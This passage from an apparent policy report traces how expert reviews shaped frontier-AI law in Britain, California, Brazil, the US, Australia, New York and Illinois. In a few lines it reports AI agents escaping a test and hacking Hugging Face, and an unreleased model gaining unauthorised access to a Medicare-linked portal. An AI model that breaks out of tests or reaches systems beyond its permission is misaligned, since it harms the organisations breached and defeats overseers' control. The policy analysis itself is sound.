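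Outsiders can't yet tell how well the rest of the reporting system works. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are all exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summaries are not due until January 2027. Published frameworks and model reports are easier to judge. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) argues that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, and that the state should make companies accept more independent evaluators. This is one writer's assessment, but it concerns the part of the California report's advice that the legislature weakened most.

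Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defended the law in November 2026 as a first step that would generate evidence for later policy. They also wrote that California needed to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. They listed several choices still open, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. One of the 13 writers, Michael Chen, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which has to decide how to prioritize the reports.

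LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described Newsom's September executive order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting November proposals would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California, the state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets each large developer write its own. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

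Two other new laws address the shortage of auditors that had worried commenters in 2025. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved bodies that assess AI models, and the state must publish its criteria for approving these bodies by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm, the court may consider such an assessment, but the assessment does not decide the case. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. According to Moses, neither law requires developers to be audited.

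The November proposals are not yet law. Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. If the legislature passes mandatory independent testing in 2027 without such a vote, the testing will begin in January 2028, two years before the audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have started.

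## What followed the British paper in law and policy

Britain had no law on frontier AI when the UK government published its discussion paper in October 2023, and it still had none in early December 2026. In between, the government founded an institute to test AI models, commissioned an international scientific assessment, and promised a law that never reached Parliament. The paper most clearly affected what the institute tests. Its influence on the rest is harder to show, because ministers had planned or announced most of it before the paper was public.

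### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, less than a week after the paper came out, 28 countries and the EU agreed a joint statement on AI risk at the Bletchley Park summit. The statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), covers much the same dangers as the paper but gives them different weight.

| Subject | Discussion paper | Bletchley Declaration |
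|---|---|---|
| What counts as frontier AI | General-purpose models only | General-purpose models, and narrow systems that could cause harm |
| Harms to society | One of three main chapters on risk | Mostly in a general passage about all AI; disinformation also appears under frontier risks |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, disinformation, biological and chemical weapons | "Intentional misuse", with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
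| Loss of control | Two ways it could happen, with evidence for each step | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Disagreement among experts | Reported for the most extreme risks | Not mentioned |
| What to do | More research | Research, safety testing, openness by developers, and each country's own policies |

The paper and the Declaration define frontier AI in almost the same words. The government had already used this definition to plan the summit, so the delegates need not have taken it from the paper. Where the paper and the summit plans differ, the Declaration matches the plans by including some narrow systems and concentrating on misuse and loss of control. British officials had also been in talks with other governments since September, so much of the Declaration was probably written before delegates saw the paper.

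The record of the discussions is closer to the British package. The UK government published summaries of the first day's eight roundtables. It reported that the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, the same words GO-Science had used in its companion paper. The session on misuse concluded that the latest models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people, which is similar to the claim the main paper took from the intelligence assessment.

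It may well have been the British hosts who brought the package's language into the summit, because their government wrote up the points after discussing them with each chair. The matching wording therefore doesn't show that the paper persuaded any foreign delegate.

The UK government credited the paper afterwards. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the paper as "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology minister Paul Scully stated that the paper and demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce had "informed" those who attended. Both accounts come from the government that hosted the summit, and neither gives an example of anyone who changed their mind.

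Some of the roughly 150 participants wanted to go much further than the paper. The Chair's Summary lists eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. Several people suggested turning companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Others suggested requiring developers to prove some models safe before release, and having governments test models during training. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, chaired a roundtable that concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Sunak had said six days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate.

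### How the paper shaped the AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech that he used to release the paper, so public reaction to the paper can't have prompted it. Ministers may have read drafts, but they also had an older reason to act, which was the release of ChatGPT. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) begins with that release and calls it "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government had already put £100 million into the taskforce that preceded the institute.

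The paper helped to determine the AI Safety Institute's work. The institute cites it when describing its approach to testing, and refers to the paper's three areas of risk: misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems. This is the most direct link between the paper and later government action, because the institute itself said it used the paper.

The paper may also have influenced the institute's plans for "human uplift" evaluations, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. According to the paper, studies of weapons risk lacked this comparison. Researchers elsewhere were also asking for it, so the institute might have made it anyway.

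The UK's AI Safety Institute later worked on a narrower range of risks than the paper had covered. According to its *Fourth progress report*, the tests it ran in April 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

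The institute also lacked legal powers, so officials had no remedy when a company didn't cooperate. At the summit, companies had agreed that their next models should undergo independent testing, and this voluntary agreement had let the institute start within weeks. But Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

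### The International AI Safety Report

In his speech, Sunak also proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, that would publish a report on the state of AI science. The countries at Bletchley agreed on 2 November to support it. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work and provided the secretariat. A panel of national representatives advised the writers.

The UK government asked Bengio's team to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, without producing new material or making recommendations on policy or regulation. The team had to publish before the next summit, which Scully expected within six months. The first edition's pace was therefore close to that of a rapid review, though it had far more authors than such reviews usually do.

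| Date | Edition | Next summit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul, May 2024 |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris, February 2025 |
| October and November 2025 | Two short updates on recent developments | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi, February 2026 |

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists 100 experts as contributors to the first full edition, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The report has since moved from the government's website to its own.

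The British paper contributed to the international report in at least two ways. Bengio had reviewed the paper, and the report's interim edition, like the paper, has a chapter on conditions that make many different risks worse. But dozens of new authors searched and debated the literature again, and a summit with the same agenda could have commissioned the report without the paper. The Californian working group relied on the international report, and SB 53 took much from the working group, so the British paper has a real connection to that statute. The connection is very weak, because each set of authors had its own evidence and could have written much the same thing without the earlier work.

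The British government had other priorities when it received the international report. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, sent the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January 2025. His letter began with the government's new plan to use AI to "accelerate growth".

### The law that never came

In his statement after the summit, Scully had promised a "robust domestic regulatory framework" and a response by the end of 2023 to the consultation on the government's AI regulation white paper. In its response, which came in February 2024, the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but only once it understood the risks better. Meanwhile, existing regulators would apply the laws they already had.

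Labour went further before the general election that July. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026). The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation.

No AI bill followed the paper. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a planned bill to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. It reported that work on a safety law had lapsed by September 2026.

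In the meantime, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers one relevant power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, they had not used it by October. The power concerns a harm that the 2023 paper discussed, but it falls well short of the duties on model developers that Labour had promised, and there is no sign that the paper prompted it.

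Pressure for a broader law grew after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and demanded immediate action, mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy.

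According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), ministers rejected a proposal for an emergency "kill switch" because blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. But a government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient".

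### New measures in autumn 2026

The government announced its first substantial response on 12 October. Under the plans in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials would:

- use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems, after two pilots that had found and fixed more than 1,000;
- consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including how companies report serious AI incidents and near misses;
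- prepare for emergencies caused by AI agents, which could spread faster than those that governments usually face;
- support methods of verifying developers' claims about how they built and tested their models.

The Cabinet Office named loss of control among the dangers that the bill might address. In 2023 this had been the subject of the discussion paper's most speculative chapter. Events explain the change more simply than the paper's influence does. AI agents had by then attacked real organisations, so ministers did not need a review to know that loss of control could happen.

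Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also gave recent reasons for the urgency in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), citing "extraordinary predictions" that the public had heard "in recent weeks" from AI companies and their employees. He did not mention the 2023 paper in that passage. He praised the AI Security Institute, which now has over a hundred technical experts, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

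Within days the government tabled a new clause for the cyber bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the law. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it.

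This clause would give Britain stronger powers over developers than anything it had proposed since 2023. But because it is part of a bill to protect essential services, it might not cover a dangerous model that no hospital, utility or data centre used. When the Prime Minister's office promised on 30 November to pass the bill, its summary covered data centres, IT providers, fines and a requirement to report attacks within 24 hours, but left out any power over AI developers.

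### Ten gaps, most of them familiar

Parliament meanwhile produced its own quick review. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that the inquiry began on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The committee then heard from representatives of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by officials and the AI Security Institute. MPs agreed the first report on 10 November, 28 days after the inquiry began.

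The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's defences. Most would have been familiar to anyone who attended Bletchley. The table pairs each gap with the closest idea in the eight roundtable summaries or the chair's list of ambitious policies.

| Gap identified in November 2026 | Closest idea at Bletchley in November 2023 |
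|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Standards for how often a model may fail |
| Legal power to obtain access to models | Turning voluntary commitments into legal duties |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Standard tests from trusted third parties |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Government tests early in training |
| Evidence of safety before release | Proof that certain models are safe before deployment |
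| Compulsory incident reporting | None |
| Power to stop a model | Restrictions on development, or even a pause |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Particular caution about open models, which developers can't recall |
| Liability and compensation | Clearer application of existing liability rules |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

Eight of the ten therefore had some precursor in 2023, and the two that didn't are both in SB 53. The matches are loose, and people were discussing these ideas well outside the summit, so the table doesn't show that MPs took them from Bletchley. But it makes it hard to argue that Britain went without a law for lack of ideas about what to put in one.

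The committee relied on evidence much newer than the 2023 discussion paper. The first six notes of its report cite witnesses at its hearings, a government assessment of AI from January 2026, an OECD paper from October 2025 and a speech by the head of MI5 from October 2026. They do not cite the discussion paper. MPs wanted to know what models could do now, which they could not learn from a description of models from 2023.

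Yet the committee drew on testimony from the AI Security Institute, which had come out of the summit. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and based several of its complaints on the institute's lack of power. The committee wanted ministers to combine targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and to explain how these would work together.

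The institute also supplied the evidence for the next policy change. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since earlier that year, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Burnham had asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. He created a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact's four aims are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

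### Competing explanations for the missing law

Sunak attributed the lack of a statute to ignorance of the technology. On this view, the paper worked as intended, since it called for more research and the government set up two bodies to do or summarise research. The paper did not recommend a statute, so the absence of one does not prove that ministers ignored it. Brent Mittelstadt rejected Sunak's premise on the day of the speech. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on AI's ethical and social risks and how to reduce them.

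Uncertainty about whether the danger was real explains the choice made in 2023 fairly well. But by 2024 the governing party had promised binding rules, and by late 2026 the Prime Minister was describing a "dangerous tipping point", so ministers were no longer waiting to find out.

Narayan made a better version of the argument, that the state has to build expertise before it can enforce a law. He pointed out that Parliament's early laws to protect child workers achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors. The example is apt, but it also supports his critics, because Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them the power to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has had experts for several years and still needs a company's permission for access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls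 for regulation grow. A law might damage the institute's relations with developers, but it would also make the institute less dependent on their goodwill.

Ministers' enthusiasm for growth is another explanation. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Narayan replied that the country's prosperity "will be led by science, technology and AI" and that the government would use AI to drive growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that the government had concentrated on growth, though the committee acknowledged that the government had taken steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

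Britain's dependence on foreign models has become the government's main public argument against a law to slow frontier AI. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that such a law would be "counterproductive" if the country lost access to the best models as a result. Those models come first from the United States and then from China. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* that Reynolds also thought no single country could legislate for the problem. Chatham House agrees in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that global limits need American and Chinese support.

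This is a strong objection to a British law that slows development, but a weak one to a law requiring disclosure. A company that already publishes a safety framework for California could give Britain the same document at almost no cost. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Unlike Britain, the EU has a comprehensive AI law. If that law caused the entire difference, it affected about 4% of releases, though other European rules probably account for some of them.

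Ministers have also disagreed with campaigners, and sometimes with one another's earlier plans, about what a law should cover. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes legislators as torn between preventing a catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already causes. The plan to add copyright to the safety bill shows how disputes over scope can cause delay, since each new subject brings its own opponents. In autumn 2026, Narayan even cited copyright as a reason to have no bill, saying that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material may lead to a civil claim by the owners, which is different from a ban.

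Others suspect the companies' influence. The Lords committee that criticised the government's focus in 2024 also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In her letter of September 2026, Onwurah said Matt Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair a public research agency. Clifford had helped to organise Bletchley as Sunak's representative and later advised the prime minister on AI. Her complaint about the appointment is fair, but it isn't evidence that any company stopped the bill, and Anthropic supported SB 53 in California.

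Growth and dependence best explain why there was still no law after 2024. As evidence of danger accumulated, the stated reason changed from "we don't understand it yet" to "we might lose access". The people in charge changed too, so this was not one government searching for excuses. But the shift suggests that better evidence about risk would not have produced a statute by itself. Ministers also needed an estimate of how much a particular law would reduce growth or access, and nobody asked for one when commissioning the 2023 paper or the international report.

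## Commissioned reviews and legislation elsewhere

In Britain and California, the people who reviewed the evidence left writing a law to others. Brazil's Senate asked its experts to draft a bill. The US State Department paid for a plan that only Congress could have carried out. Australia's government reversed its policy twice in under a year. New York and Illinois mostly adapted California's statute.

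### Brazil's commission of jurists

The president of Brazil's Senate set up a commission of jurists on 17 February 2022. When the commission presented its work to the Senate, it recalled that he had wanted a single text to replace the three AI bills already before legislators. The members held public hearings, invited written submissions and compared other countries' laws. Palhares and Villela (2023) report in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* that the members also relied on OECD recommendations, as one of the three earlier bills had.

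The Brazilian commission approved its report on 1 December 2022 in a 48-minute meeting (Senado Federal, 2022) and delivered it five days later. The work took 292 days in total, a month longer than the Californian report, but the commission also produced a complete bill.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before that meeting. The jurists had finished drafting a law on AI just before language models came to dominate the debate, and senators later had to add rules on generative and general-purpose AI. A draft law goes out of date as easily as a finding does, and it is harder to correct once it becomes a bill because each change needs enough votes.

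Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, introduced the jurists' text as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. In August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it together with other AI bills, according to Senator Eduardo Gomes's report for the committee. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments before the parties reached a deal, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate approved it five days later, two years after the jurists delivered their draft.

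The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets stricter duties for the riskier ones. It starts from how people use AI. Newsom seemed to prefer that approach in his veto message, but his working group did not pursue it. The bill's structure came from the jurists and survived the amendments, so their commission shaped what the Senate passed more directly than the Californian group shaped SB 53.

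The bill's text also helped critics, because they could argue about specific clauses, while people who commented on the Californian draft had only principles to respond to. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), an alliance of digital rights groups, published a technical note on the bill arguing that AI would entrench structural discrimination unless developers built in transparency and diversity from the start.

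A commission of jurists will probably write a coherent statute, but lawyers have no special ability to judge what AI can do or where it is heading, so the members may not notice when an engineer tells them something doubtful. Combining the evidence and the draft law in one document also makes it harder for a senator to accept the findings and reject the law.

The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* records the two votes of December 2024. The Senate's approval did not make the bill law, and it then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

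### The State Department's action plan

The American review was slower and proposed much harsher measures. In October 2022 the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, to assess the security risks of what the company called "weaponized and misaligned AI", as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. Gladstone completed the plan 16 months later, on 26 February 2024, so it was not a rapid review by any definition. It is useful here because of its method and who commissioned it.

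Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote in *Defense in Depth* that their views were not those of the State Department or the US government. They relied heavily on conversations with about 200 people. According to Claims Journal (2024), these included American, British and Canadian officials, large cloud companies, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI developers.

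Interviews can reveal things nobody has published, such as what a developer's staff think of its security. But outsiders can't check what an unnamed employee said, and people who agree to talk about catastrophic risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The list of interviewees also doesn't obviously include developers of open models, who would have been among the first to suffer from strict limits.

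The paper proposed that the government begin with interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. The government would use the time gained to build up basic oversight, then create a regulatory agency, and finally extend the rules to other countries.

*Time* first reported in March 2024 that Gladstone wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. The new agency would choose the limit, and Gladstone suggested a level just above what developers had used for the best models of the day. SB 53 allows companies to pass its compute threshold but requires those that do to publish documents and report incidents.

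Such a ban needs much stronger evidence than a reporting rule, and it would have become less effective as algorithms improved. The agency would have had to keep lowering the figure, outlawing models that companies could legally have trained a year earlier.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban. He pointed out that existing policy used compute thresholds to require more transparency, not to prohibit training. *Time* described Gladstone as a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI, so it had some commercial interest in officials taking the subject seriously. The client that paid for the plan presumably knew this.

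No bill in Congress is known to have drawn on the plan. In March 2026, the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still described states as regulating frontier models "in the absence of federal legislation". Two likely reasons are that the plan's proposals were radical and that the State Department commissioned it. The department conducts foreign policy and can't create a domestic regulator, and no congressional committee had asked for the plan. In Brazil, by contrast, the man who ordered the draft also introduced it as a bill.

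### Australia's report of 2023 and the guardrails

In February 2023, Ed Husic, then Australia's science minister, requested a report on generative AI through the government's science council. He needed it within weeks and received it on 24 March. Genevieve Bell, Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq wrote the *Rapid Response Information Report* with help from other specialists. The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which represents the country's national academies, organised the work.

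Husic asked what opportunities and risks these models would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing about them. A team can answer the second question in a few weeks by reading. The first is much harder, and more time would not have helped greatly, since no literature in 2023 could show what language models would be doing in 2033. The report supplied information and left the choice of policy to the minister. One of its warnings was that a few large companies, mostly American, controlled the technology.

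The public saw the report on 1 June, 69 days after Husic did. The government released a discussion paper on AI regulation the same day, and ACOLA welcomed both documents in one statement. Richard Holden, its board chair, said that decision-makers and the public needed to better understand AI's risks and opportunities, as the technology academy ATSE (2023) also reported. A short factual report suited that purpose because it gave people responding to the consultation a common starting point.

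More than 500 submissions followed. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. At that point the 2023 review looked like the first step towards a law.

Fifteen months later the government dropped the idea. The national AI plan of December 2025 ruled out a standalone AI Act and relied on existing laws, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains that a new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI and advise existing regulators. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called the change in policy "a major reversal". Parker and Weatherall had contributed to the 2023 report.

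The reversal did not contradict that report, which had not recommended guardrails. The reversal came after Husic, who had ordered the review, lost his ministry in May 2025 and could no longer use it. In August, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had also recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked where existing law fell short. The commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

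This second review had the advantage of answering the question ministers were then asking, which was about growth. But the A$116 billion figure is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what guardrails would cost. If the guardrails had delayed 2% of that gain, the cost would have been about A$2.3 billion, which the government could have compared with the harm the guardrails might prevent.

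### Australia's seven-week review of 2026

The government began to change course again in mid-2026. On 20 July it announced priorities for AI consumer safety that pointed to reforms in areas such as privacy, work and automated decisions by federal agencies. A month later Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine AI and whether existing law is adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

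OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its unreleased models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The breach happened in June, while the model was doing an internet research task. On 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review.

This remit was far more precise than Husic's. It asked for recommendations on five subjects:

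- what companies and agencies should report, to whom, and above what threshold;
- who in government should manage an AI incident and share information about it;
- what AI companies must disclose, and how they must cooperate, during an incident;
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement deter such incidents;
- how departments can protect their networks.

Officials can deal with most of this in weeks, because it depends on statutes, procedures and the record of one event rather than on forecasts of what AI will do. They also had material that outside scholars would struggle to get.

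The government was reviewing itself, which was a disadvantage. The Prime Minister's department led the work with the cyber security coordinator, the electronic intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, the agency whose portal the model had entered. Services Australia had to take part because it knew the most about the breach, but its staff had an interest in how the review explained it. The terms of reference do not mention an independent member.

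On 10 November, 47 days after publishing the remit, the Australian government released 18 recommendations and accepted them all. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*, it did not release the findings or the report. Britain, by contrast, had published its evidence in 2023 without advice. The Australian government may have good reason to withhold how an AI agent got into a government website, but it is harder to see why the public can't read the officials' analysis of whether existing offences are adequate.

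Some of the advice was also cautious. The third recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so a government that accepts it commits only to considering such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

On the same day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for a regulator with power to impose large penalties on frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure during development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out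 new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

Ministers had evidently decided on mandatory reporting by the time they published advice to consider it. They may have read drafts of the review or decided separately. The breach probably mattered more than either, and White presents the new rules as the government's response to it. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions wider unease after several hacking incidents involving AI companies.

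The planned law would place duties on the companies that build the most capable models, whereas the 2024 guardrails mainly covered high-risk uses, such as decisions that affect someone's rights. A business that uses a flawed program to choose whom to hire could therefore escape the new duties entirely.

The third recommendation improves on SB 53 in one respect. It covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so a company might have to report that a model had acted against its developer's intentions even if nobody was hurt. Under California's law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

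### New York and Illinois

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, 13 days before the draft of the Californian report appeared, so the bill could not have come from that report. A more likely model is SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Both bills used a threshold of $100 million in training costs to decide which developers to cover.

The original New York bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, mentions in the same passage that the Californian group recommended third-party audits. The bill came before that recommendation, so the similarity is not evidence that the group influenced the bill, though it could easily be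 mistaken for it.

California's SB 53 had a much clearer influence on the final law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, writing in her memo that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley describes it as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The two laws now have "largely identical scope", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for developers to report critical safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

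The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the RAISE Act draws heavily on "trust but verify", the Californian report's central principle. Four of the report's contributors were at Carnegie, so Carnegie's staff know the report well but also have a reason to see its influence. MultiState notes that New York legislators had removed whistleblower protections from their bill, although the Californian group considered these important. New York seems more likely to have taken the principle from SB 53, along with the definitions, than directly from the group's advice.

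Illinois followed California and New York on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled in significant part on those states' laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows their definitions and thresholds. Supporters wanted the laws to be similar. According to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois, legislators estimated that the three states made up roughly 40% of the American AI market, enough to set something like a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the approach and called it "reverse federalism".

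Copying a statute is quick and spares companies from following three sets of rules, but it also carries over the faults in the statute's definitions. The Californian group had advised making thresholds easy to change. Each state that adopts the same thresholds makes them harder to change, because the first state to change them breaks the common standard.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53, under which the first audits would have come two years later than those in Illinois.

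The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Like the audit clause that California removed, this falls short of the independent model testing that the Californian group wanted. A company can pass such an audit even if its framework is weak. But if a developer uses one framework for all three states, the audit will in practice cover all three, so California may get some of the benefit of a rule it rejected.

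The table compares the four commissioned reviews.

| Review | Commissioner | Time taken | Authors | Method | Main advice | Legislative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | President of the Senate | 292 days | Commission of jurists | Hearings, submissions and comparison of laws | A complete draft law based on levels of risk | Senate passed an amended bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies |
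| United States, 2022–24 | State Department | 16 months | Three authors at Gladstone AI | Analysis and about 200 conversations | Interim safeguards, a ban on training above a compute limit, a new regulator | No federal law; no bill known to have drawn on it |
| Australia, 2023 | Science minister | Weeks | Four academics, with other specialists | Expert summary of research and foreign policies | Information only | Consultation and proposed guardrails, dropped in December 2025 |
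| Australia, 2026 | Australian government | 47 days | Officials from several agencies | Internal review; findings unpublished | 18 recommendations, including to consider mandatory reporting | Government accepted all 18 and announced legislation the same day |

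## How to tell whether a review changed a law

Politicians credit expert reviews whether or not they follow them, so that credit alone is weak evidence that a review changed a law. But legislatures keep dated versions of bills, committee analyses and hearing transcripts, and anyone who knows what kind of influence to look for can use these records to check whether a review had it.

### Three ways to use research

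Scholars distinguish three ways that officials use research. In instrumental use, an official lets research decide a specific question, such as how many days a company should have to report an incident. In conceptual use, research changes how she understands a problem, so that she asks different questions afterwards. In symbolic use, she cites research to justify something she had already decided. Surveys of officials in government agencies find that all three are common, though people may be slow to admit to symbolic use. Officials can also use unfinished research as a reason to put off acting.

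The American scholar Carol Weiss thought that most people looked for the wrong kind of research use. In a 1977 article, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven ways of thinking about research use. Weiss hoped that researchers who understood them would be more effective and less disappointed.

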